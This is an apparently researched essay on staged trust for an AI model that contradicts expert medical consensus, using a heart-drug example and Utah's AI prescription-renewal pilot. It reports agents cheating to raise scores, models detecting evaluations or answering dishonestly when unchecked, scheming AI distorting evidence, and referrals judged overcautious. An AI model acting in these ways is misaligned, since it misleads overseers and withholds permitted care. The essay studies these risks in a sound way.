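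Finnveden also proposes that a red team, a group that plays the attacker, make the AI as subtly misleading as possible. Other people would then make forecasts with the AI's advice. Finnveden concludes that if they believe terrible forecasts, people should assume a scheming AI could mislead them about long-range questions too. Noticing the deception would be only moderately reassuring, because a more capable AI might mislead them in ways the red team didn't think of.

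A lesson that works for short-range forecasts can also fail for longer ones. Trials of similar drugs may be a good guide to next year's results because patients and treatments hardly change in a year, but they change a great deal in 40 years. Forecasts by models trained only on old text could show which lessons still hold over that period. The claim about the two disorders has no result to check it against, however long we wait.

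### Honest answers and believable answers

Even a perfect record on questions that people can check may not show that a model is honest. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 Alignment Research Center report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, explains why with an example. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch the diamond through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI might then have information that the diamond is gone while people still see it on the screen.

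To train the AI to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", the people ask about many situations and reward the answers they mark as correct. An AI could earn full marks either by reporting what its own information shows or by predicting what a person watching the screen would believe. Both methods give the same answers whenever the people can tell what happened, so however many such questions they ask, they can't tell which method the AI is using. If they also mark some cases in which the picture on the screen has fooled them, they will reward the AI for predicting their beliefs and penalise it for being honest.

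The model's record on the heart drug has the same weakness. Trial results can show whether it was right about five-year effects, but no such results exist for 40-year effects. On those, it may give whatever answer its graders in training would have found most convincing. That answer could still contradict the cardiologists, because the graders may not have been cardiologists and may have liked well-argued attacks on official advice.

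### From weak teachers to strong students

Researchers can study a small version of this problem by using a weak AI model in place of the human teacher. In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, which made many mistakes, and looked at whether the strong models copied the mistakes. They called it weak-to-strong generalisation when a student did better than its teacher. The usual measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

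gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. In OpenAI's experiments on language tasks, GPT-4 learned from a model at about the level of GPT-2 and typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, much better than its teacher but well below its ceiling.

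AI agents have since improved the methods. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that two of its researchers, working with small open models, had recovered 23% of the gap in seven days. A team of Claude agents then recovered 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder reported that the team consisted of nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, and that the improvement disappeared in production.

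Anthropic also found that the agents sometimes raised their scores by cheating in ways the researchers had not anticipated. The researchers could measure success only because they had the correct answers. Anthropic argues that a general solution would make it possible to work on problems whose outcomes nobody can grade, but a score of 97% on gradable problems doesn't show that a method is general.

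### From easy questions to hard ones

People could instead train a model only on easy questions, where they can be sure of the answers, and hope it improves on hard ones. Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that this worked almost as well as training on hard questions, but newer evidence is less encouraging.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated how hard each question in six benchmarks was from the answers of thousands of models. They used a formula from educational testing:

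chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and an 88% chance when its ability is two points higher. Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. The seven models had up to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than today's best models.

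The models improved most on groups close in difficulty to the one they had trained on. The benefit shrank as the gap widened, and eventually some models did worse than before the training. The results varied between benchmarks. On school mathematics problems, training on one level moderately helped the Qwen models at other levels, but mostly did not help the Llama models.

The study also found that the questions people consider hard are often not the ones that are hard for models. The number of reasoning steps in a solution correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on one mathematics benchmark and −0.08 on another. The health service therefore can't assume that five-year questions are easier for the model than 40-year questions just because people can check the five-year ones.

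Questions can differ in form as well as difficulty, and *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compares the two. Most training methods that used only simple problems also helped with more complex problems in the same form. They helped very little, or even hurt, when the same kind of problem appeared in a different form, although training in two stages helped considerably. The claim about the two disorders differs in form from a trial forecast, so success with forecasts may be only weak evidence for it.

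### Learning without correct answers

Another approach uses no human answers at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label a set of statements true or false and searched for the labels that fit together best, using this score:

score = α × predictability − contradictions

Predictability is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. Contradictions are pairs of labels that can't both be right, such as two different answers to the same sum that are both marked true. The constant α sets the balance between predictability and contradictions.

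On mathematics and common misconceptions, models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct labels. The method also worked on a task that people do badly, which was to tell which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. People were right 60% of the time, and the model was right 80% of the time. This is some evidence that people can draw out a model's knowledge even on questions they judge poorly.

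But the labels can be consistent with one another and still track the wrong thing. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to guess this rule, and the method did no better than chance. In a check on expert consensus, the most prominent pattern in the model may be what experts accept rather than what is true. Labels that follow expert opinion would be easy to predict from one another, but they would be wrong in exactly the cases where the experts are wrong.

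In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of such methods, along with methods that train on easy questions, and found none that worked reliably. They gave the methods correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, then added a note that some character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

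The methods were also overconfident. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with statements about what society ought to do, which have no agreed answer. Some methods were good at telling right mathematics from wrong, but were about as confident on the political statements as on the mathematics. A health service that trusted such a method for its confidence and its accuracy on mathematics would have no warning when it asked a question the model could not answer.

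Most consensus positions are probably right, so a set of them would contain few false examples to learn from. Canavan and colleagues studied a similar case by testing methods for spotting malicious computer commands when 99% or 100% of the examples provided were safe. They measured how often a method ranked a safe command above a malicious one, where guessing gives 50%. Only one method, trained on simple questions about which of two numbers is larger, exceeded 75%. It reached 87% with a model of 70 billion parameters but only 67% with one of 8 billion. Training on easy questions can therefore work surprisingly well on a very different task, but a checker can't rely on it.

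Canavan and colleagues accept that some of their tests were unrealistic, and they didn't cover every method. They could detect these failures because they knew the right answers. Someone using the same methods on questions with no known answers might not notice a problem until a serious failure occurred.

### Models that recognise tests

A track record is a good guide only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is checking its answers. Developers have reported that some of their models show signs of detecting when they are being evaluated, which gives reason to doubt this. Such detection makes good test results weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that the model behaves differently in tests.

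A model could behave differently on uncheckable questions without recognising when it is being tested. It would only need to recognise that an answer can't be checked, which is obvious when the question is about the next 40 years. Its record on trial forecasts would then show only how it answers when it can be checked.

In a 2025 essay on automating AI safety research, Carlsmith discusses this risk for AI systems that scheme, meaning they pursue power while hiding their aims. Such a system could deliberately distort the evidence about how its behaviour carries over from one kind of task to another. Carlsmith thought the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming.

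The health service can test whether the model is less accurate when told that its answers cannot be checked. It would choose 200 questions whose answers it holds but has never published. For a random half, it would tell the model that a study will settle the question next month, and for the rest, that no study is possible. Suppose the model gets 90 of the first hundred right and 75 of the second. The gap is 15 points, with a margin of error of about 10, so the service should give less weight to the model's record on ordinary forecasts when deciding whether to trust it on questions that cannot be checked. Finding no gap would be reassuring, unless the model could tell that the second description was false.

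### Using checkable research to check the rest

Carlsmith is more optimistic about AI systems that aren't scheming. People can evaluate work by examining it directly or by examining the process that produced it. For a physics textbook, they could check the equations or find out whether the professors who wrote it are reliable. When the work is too hard to judge directly, the process matters more. For an AI, examining the process means studying how its behaviour carries over from tasks people can judge to tasks they can't.

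Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. Some research has a clear numerical goal, such as predicting text more accurately. Ordinary science usually has no single number, but experiments and mathematics help settle disputes. People can evaluate what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which includes much of philosophy and speculation about the future, only by thinking and arguing. Their record there is weaker, with disagreements that persist for a very long time. This division largely matches the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, though Carlsmith focuses on the tools people have for evaluating the work.

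Carlsmith proposes automating the research that experiments can check, then using large amounts of it to build better ways of checking the rest. AI systems could run thousands of experiments on debate and similar methods, on how training generalizes, and on tools that examine a model's internal workings. People could test each improvement before relying on it. Carlsmith considers it a real possibility that even the best checking methods will be of limited help.

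The plan is most convincing for claims that only look uncheckable. Carlsmith points out that Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but people could test its predictions. Similarly, researchers might find that a change in kidney function after three years on a drug predicts deaths decades later. The health service could then check a consequence of the model's 40-year claim in three years. The claim about the two disorders may have no such consequence, and people would then have to trust a method that worked on other questions without being able to test it on this one.

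### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

An AI can also make its answers easier to judge by teaching people the concepts they lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself.

The researchers compared the lines of play AlphaZero preferred with the ones it rejected, and treated each pattern in its internal calculations that separated the two as a candidate concept. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then tested that version on new positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those patterns fitted human games at least as well as AlphaZero's own.

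Four top grandmasters took part, including current and former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The table shows how many they solved.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
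|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one position, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, which tempted the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparent waste of time was useful because the pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, so White could later give up the queen and still come out ahead. The grandmaster had missed the move but was able to judge it after seeing AlphaZero's calculations, calling it clever and explaining why it worked.

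The study is small and had no comparison group. The grandmasters may have improved partly because the first puzzles taught them to look for strange moves, though players this good already do that. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that in the final test the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another. The results also don't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The filters kept fewer than 2% of the candidates, although many of the rest may have been familiar ideas or patterns specific to one position.

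A more basic limitation is that the study counted an answer as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero. That is reasonable in chess, because AlphaZero's victories show that its moves are usually good. But cardiologists who came to agree with the model about the heart drug might have learned something true or merely been persuaded, so the service should score their predictions against real outcomes. It could have the model teach 20 cardiologists to spot a misleading trial, give another 20 a lesson on an unrelated subject, and ask all 40 to predict which of 50 older trials later failed to hold up. If the first group did clearly better, its members would have a skill they could apply to the 40-year claim themselves.

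### Errors that nobody notices

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) warns that AI tools for finding the truth could steer people's beliefs away from it without anyone noticing. The paper calls this epistemic misalignment. If developers train a tool on a measure that only roughly tracks the truth, a strong enough tool may score very well on the measure while drifting away from the truth, even if it isn't seeking power or trying to deceive anyone.

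Forecasting is less exposed to this problem, because results eventually reveal errors. Forethought considers conceptual research the most exposed. People are bad at telling whether an explanation clarifies something or just feels satisfying, so training an AI on what they find helpful could easily reward persuasion. Very long-range forecasts have a similar problem, because nobody can learn the right answers in time.

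Carlsmith's plan relies on AI systems to help build the methods that will check later AI systems. Forethought raises a serious objection by asking how people can make sure that subtle errors in the first systems shrink instead of growing. Suppose an AI checker misleads people on 2% of questions without their noticing, and they use it to build the next one. If each new checker makes 80% as many unnoticed errors as the one before, the rate falls to about 0.7% after five more generations, but if each makes 120% as many, it rises to about 5%.

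Researchers can measure whether the errors are growing, and fix the method if they are, when the questions have known answers. For other questions, they have to assume that the errors behave the same way. Forethought suggests studying how current tools fail and working out what accuracy means where there is no clear right answer, but says it has no clear picture of a solution. It also worries that people will come to trust flawed tools so widely that better ones can't replace them.

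For the 40-year claim, the health service could ask the model to mark which steps of its argument rely on kinds of reasoning that did well in the forecasting laboratory, and have a statistician check the list. Suppose four of the five steps qualify, and the fifth is that damage from the side effects keeps building up at the same rate for 40 years. The service has no evidence that the model is good at judging claims like the fifth, so its confidence in the whole argument should be no higher than its own confidence in that step. It can also start recording side effects in the national register now, which would show within ten years whether the damage is still building up at the same rate.

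## Giving the model authority in stages

Staged trust is a middle course between ignoring the model and obeying it. The health service gives the model a little more authority at a time, and each increase depends on measured performance. Hospitals train surgeons in much the same way. A trainee first assists, then operates with a senior surgeon in the room, and operates alone only after doing that well many times.

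### Five stages of authority

The table lists five stages for a model that contradicts expert consensus. The thresholds are suggestions, and a checker should adjust them to the harm a mistake would do.

| Stage | What happens after a dissent | Evidence needed to reach this stage | What moves the model down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record it | The service files the dissent and changes nothing | A saved copy of the model version and its instructions | (lowest stage) |
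| 2. Show it to experts | Specialists must answer it in writing | Accurate key citations, and the same answer for different users | An invented source, or answers that change with the user |
| 3. Review the evidence | The service must re-examine the question within six months | A backtest or scored forecasts suggesting that at least a quarter of its dissents are right | Fewer than 3 of the last 20 reviews found a real fault in the consensus |
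| 4. Follow it unless overruled | The model's answer stands unless a named panel gives written reasons against it | The model was right in at least 21 of 30 disputes that later evidence settled | Later evidence mostly favours the panel when it overrules the model, or a model error seriously harms a patient |
| 5. Let it decide | The answer takes effect at once, and people audit a sample | Hundreds of settled disputes, with fewer serious errors than specialists make | Audits find more serious errors than the agreed limit |

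The figure of 21 out of 30 comes from the same kind of interval as in the backtest. A model that wins 21 of 30 disputes has a true win rate of roughly 52% to 83%, so it probably does better than the specialists when they disagree. With 20 wins, the interval starts at 49%, so the model may be no better than chance.

Winning most disputes is enough only if wrongly following the model and wrongly following the experts do similar harm. Stopping the heart drug makes sense only if the chance that it works is below 10%, so the model would have to be right in more than 90% of such disputes. A model that is right exactly 90% of the time has about a 5% chance of winning 29 in a row (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). The service should therefore require 29 straight wins, or 45 wins out of 46, before letting the model's verdict stop a drug that may save lives. It could require far fewer for a decision that is cheap and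 easy to reverse, such as adding a blood test.

Each stage applies to one field, one type of question and one version of the model. Skill can be narrow even within a field. DeepMind's hurricane model, for example, beat the official forecasts of storms' paths but not of their strength. Claims that no evidence will ever settle, such as the one about the two psychiatric disorders, can't get past stage 2, because the model can't build a record on questions of that type.

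### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is giving an AI authority in stages for a much easier job than disputing expert consensus. Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI system has handled requests to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Patients prove their identity, photograph the pill bottle and answer questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in their health. The AI then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances.

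The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the rules. Although it is called a draft, all the parties had signed it by the end of October 2025.

| Phase | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the fact |
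| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus quarterly and annual reviews |

Press reports describe these phases differently from the signed Doctronic agreement. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, but the agreement counts patients across all drugs. A separate agreement with the company Legion Health for psychiatric medicines does count the first 250 requests, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase 2 as a 10% sample, but the Doctronic agreement requires physicians to review every case in that phase.

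The state can cancel the pilot at any time, and the agreement expires after 12 months unless the state grants the one extension allowed. Doctronic must report measures including how often physicians agree with the AI, but the agreement sets no score the AI must reach before the next phase. A health service should set such scores before seeing the results, because afterwards almost any result can look good enough.

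On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires clinical judgement, and that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day because a physician still reviewed every refill in phase 1, and added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every refill, that the company expected to fully automate refills soon, and that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the program was a doctor.

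### The results published in May

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals according to some reports and 97% according to others. Both figures are correct, according to Fierce Healthcare's account of the state's data. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. A second physician then reviewed those, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all the cases where the AI had recommended it.

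The 91% is the better measure of agreement. The second physicians saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so their reviews could only raise the agreement rate. If they had also checked the approved renewals and questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have agreed with the AI in 0.91 × 0.91 ≈ 83% of cases.

Physicians considered 31% of the AI's referrals to a doctor overly cautious. If those count as disagreements too, physicians agreed with 0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69 ≈ 85% of the AI's decisions overall. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as saying that in a new system "overcaution is appropriate and welcome".

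Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the AI's decisions, which is a reason for caution. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted that nobody planned an independent evaluation, but the state has since started one. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in each disagreement as minor to moderate at worst. The state did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

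### What 250 cases can show

Suppose physicians find no serious error in 250 cases. If the AI makes serious errors at a rate p, and the cases are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. The highest rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012

So 250 cases without a serious error are still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, which would mean 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. With no serious errors among the 1,250 patients in phases 1 and 2, the limit would fall to about 0.24%. Showing that serious errors are rarer than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without one.

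The limit applies to the average case and may hide a problem with one drug, because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs come to only one or two per drug. The original list included flecainide, which doctors still prescribe to some patients but which was one of the two heart-rhythm drugs that more than doubled the death rate in the 1989 trial. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide and requiring blood tests or regular physician visits for several other drugs. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about these drugs, and didn't need to wait for errors to appear in the data to do so.

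Sampling in phase 3 would detect rare errors slowly. If the AI handles 2,000 renewals a month and makes a serious error in one of every 1,000, it makes two serious errors a month. A 5% sample would include one about every ten months, and a 10% sample about every five months.

### Why agreement is the wrong test for a dissent

The Utah pilot mainly measures whether the AI agrees with physicians. This is a reasonable first test for routine renewals, where physicians are usually right, but it lowers a model's score for being right when physicians are wrong. For example, if physicians got 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, a model that got every case right would agree with them only 95% of the time.

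| Model | Wrong decisions it disputes | Right decisions it disputes | Agreement with physicians | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the physicians | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 100% | 95% |
| Dissents with good judgement | 30 of 50 | 10 of 950 | 96% | 97% |
| Makes careless errors | 0 of 50 | 40 of 950 | 96% | 91% |

The copier has the highest agreement score, but the model with good judgement is right more often. The best and worst models also have the same agreement score.

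If the heart drug were useless and on Utah's list, an AI that renewed it for every patient would get a nearly perfect agreement score. An AI that sent those patients to a doctor over doubts about the drug would probably be labelled "overly cautious". The health service can therefore use specialists' opinions to catch obvious mistakes at stages 2 and 3, but not to decide whether the model should move to stage 4.

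Agreement between a physician and an AI can't reveal facts that neither has seen. Utah's physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, which came from the patient's answers and a record of dispensed drugs. The state's memo points out that these sources may miss a new diagnosis of kidney disease if the patient doesn't mention it, and the physician and the AI would then make the same mistake. The state argues that many ordinary renewals rest on equally little information, and it recommended encouraging patients to share their medical records but not requiring it. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) makes a similar criticism, that agreement shows compliance with a protocol but doesn't prove that automated refills prevent harm.

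Doctronic's proposal contains some evidence that disagreement isn't always error. In a company study of 500 urgent-care cases, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81%. Experts who reviewed the mismatches judged the AI's performance better in 36.1% of them. A test based only on agreement would have counted all of those cases as failures. But experts were still the judges, so this kind of review can't help when the whole profession is mistaken.

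### Tests that use outcomes

A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI support. In the AI group, software rated the risk in each scan, and one radiologist read most scans while two read those with the highest risk. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan. The researchers then tracked which women were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, with no more false alarms in the AI group.

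In this trial, a cancer that appeared between screenings counted as a miss even if every radiologist would have cleared the scan. An AI that detected signs radiologists can't see would therefore get credit for finding such a cancer, but only if a radiologist acted on its warning. Radiologists made the final decisions, so the results support using AI as an assistant but don't show that it should overrule anyone. To decide whether it should, a checker would need to know what happened to the women whose scans the AI flagged and the radiologists cleared.

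The trial also has weaker evidence on the outcomes that matter most to patients. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Some cancers found by screening would never have caused symptoms, so finding more cancers doesn't necessarily save lives.

Microsoft's diagnostic study, published in Science in October 2026, compared the AI system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, and researchers compared their answers with the known diagnosis. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

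In this study, the AI could disagree with every physician and still get full marks. But the physicians were generalists working on cases that often need a specialist, so beating them doesn't show that the AI would be right when it disagreed with a consensus of specialists. The known diagnoses also came from current medicine, so the AI couldn't get credit for noticing that a whole category of disease was a mistake. No patient received treatment, so the study provides evidence only about whether the diagnoses were correct.

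Outcomes take longer to collect than opinions. Utah had agreement figures within months, while the Swedish researchers had to wait until the women's next screening was due. A health service could use agreement figures to decide which of the model's disagreements are worth pursuing, and move the model beyond stage 3 only when outcomes show that the model tends to be right.

### When the developer changes the model

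A track record is evidence about the version of the model that produced it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after learning which referrals were overly cautious. The tuned system might be better, but the 91% was measured before that tuning. Under the Utah agreement, the company is expected to keep improving the system, and the patient counts for the three phases don't restart when the model changes. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar quoted by TechTarget, warns that vendors may be able to change a tool significantly after adoption with less scrutiny than it got at first.

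Starting every new version at stage 1 would be safe but wasteful, since developers release new models every few months and a drug trial takes years. The health service could instead ask the old and new versions the same 200 questions with unpublished answers. If the old version got 180 right and the new one answers only ten differently, the health service knows before marking the new version's answers that between 170 and 190 of them are right, or 85% to 95%.

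That result would be much less reassuring if all ten changes were on questions where the old version had disputed the consensus. If it had disputed only 12 of the 200, the service could infer almost nothing about the new version from the old version's record in disputes. The comparison should include many questions on which the old version dissented, and if the two versions differ on more than a few of them, the new one should start at stage 2. Changes to the model's instructions or search tools should trigger the same test, because they can change its answers as much as retraining can.

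### Reviewers who lose skill and attention

Stages 4 and 5 are safe only if someone can still recognise a bad answer. A physician who has approved 400 good renewals in a row may barely read the next one. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, worries that designs like Utah's turn human review from a continuous check into an occasional one.

People can also lose the skill itself. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors in Poland who had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found a growth that could become cancerous in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain some of the fall.

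The health service can measure reviewers' attention by planting errors among the real cases, as Leike suggested. If reviewers catch only 60% of serious planted errors, a clean record over 250 cases is consistent with a true error rate as high as 1.2% / 0.6 = 2%. The health service can also preserve cardiologists' skill by having them judge a random tenth of the questions before they see the model's answer. Their answers would show whether they are getting worse and provide independent opinions to compare with the model's.

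### Trust that is hard to withdraw

Authority tends to spread before there is evidence to support it. Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that people approve one use of AI and "pretty quickly" end up with far more of it than they had envisioned. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, counts four such pilots in Utah by October, with two large health systems signed on. One of the newer pilots covers first-time acne prescriptions, according to Yesil, whereas Doctronic's agreement allows only renewals. This doesn't prove that Utah has been careless, since each pilot can have its own safeguards, but the state approved more pilots when there was little evidence for the first beyond its agreement with physicians.

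Withdrawing trust from a model becomes harder as people build their work around it. A hospital that has moved its renewal staff to other jobs can't easily return to manual renewals, and may explain away a bad audit. An expiry date like the one in Utah's agreement helps, because supporters must then make the case for continuing. The service should also practise working without the model for a week or two each year.

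Acting on a model's advice can also prevent people from finding its mistakes. If the health service stopped using the heart drug everywhere, it would no longer see how patients do on the drug. If the model reached stage 4 on this question, the service should first stop using the drug in a randomly chosen half of its hospitals and compare deaths between the two halves, which would provide evidence about whether the model deserved that authority.

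### Who is liable

Utah's agreement preserves injured patients' right to seek legal remedies from Doctronic. The state also promised not to discipline the company's doctors merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal. But Doctronic's terms of service said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In a May memo, the state proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals, and its later slides list updated terms among the improvements. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. Mello points out that courts haven't settled who is responsible, mostly because few people have brought such claims.

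Liability law is likely to favour doctors who follow the consensus. Courts in many countries judge a doctor partly by what other competent doctors would have done. A cardiologist who prescribes the heart drug because the guideline recommends it is therefore fairly safe from liability, even if the drug turns out to be useless. She has a much weaker defence if she stops the drug because a model disagreed and the patient then dies. Doctors may follow the guideline for this reason alone, however good the model's record is.

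The health service should therefore take responsibility itself for any decision to follow a dissent, and say so in writing before stage 4 begins. At stage 4, it should name the people on the panel who can overrule the model. At stage 5, nobody approves individual decisions, so the health service's contract with the developer should settle in advance who pays for a mistake.

### The heart drug on the ladder

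The model's dissent about the heart drug belongs at stage 3. The model's key citations were accurate, and it corrected its inconsistent numbers. If 5% of consensus positions are wrong, even the least favourable reading of the invented backtest suggests that about 27% of the model's dissents are right. If only 1% are wrong, that share could fall below a quarter, and this dissent would belong at stage 2. At stage 3, the service must review the evidence, starting with the patient records from the largest trial, while doctors keep prescribing the drug.

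Stage 4 is a long way off. The checks put the chance that the drug is useless at 34%, and stopping the drug would require more than 90%. The model would also need to win 29 settled disputes about heart drugs in a row, and it has won none.

A large new trial could justify stopping the drug without any promotion for the model. Suppose the trial with 4,300 patients in each half finds at most 7 fewer deaths per 1,000 with the drug. That result has an 88% chance if the drug is useless and a 2% chance if it saves 20 lives per 1,000. If those are the only two possibilities, the odds that the drug is useless become:

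(0.34 / 0.66) × (0.88 / 0.02) ≈ 23

That is a probability of about 96%, so the service should stop prescribing. Its decision would be based on the trial, which the cardiologists can check. The result would also count as one win towards the model's 29.

The model could also lose authority before any trial results come in. If the old patient records contradict its explanation of the largest trial, the review has found no fault in the guideline and will count against the model in its next 20 reviews. If someone finds that the model misreported a trial, it should drop to stage 1 for heart drugs until the service has checked its other reports for the same mistake.
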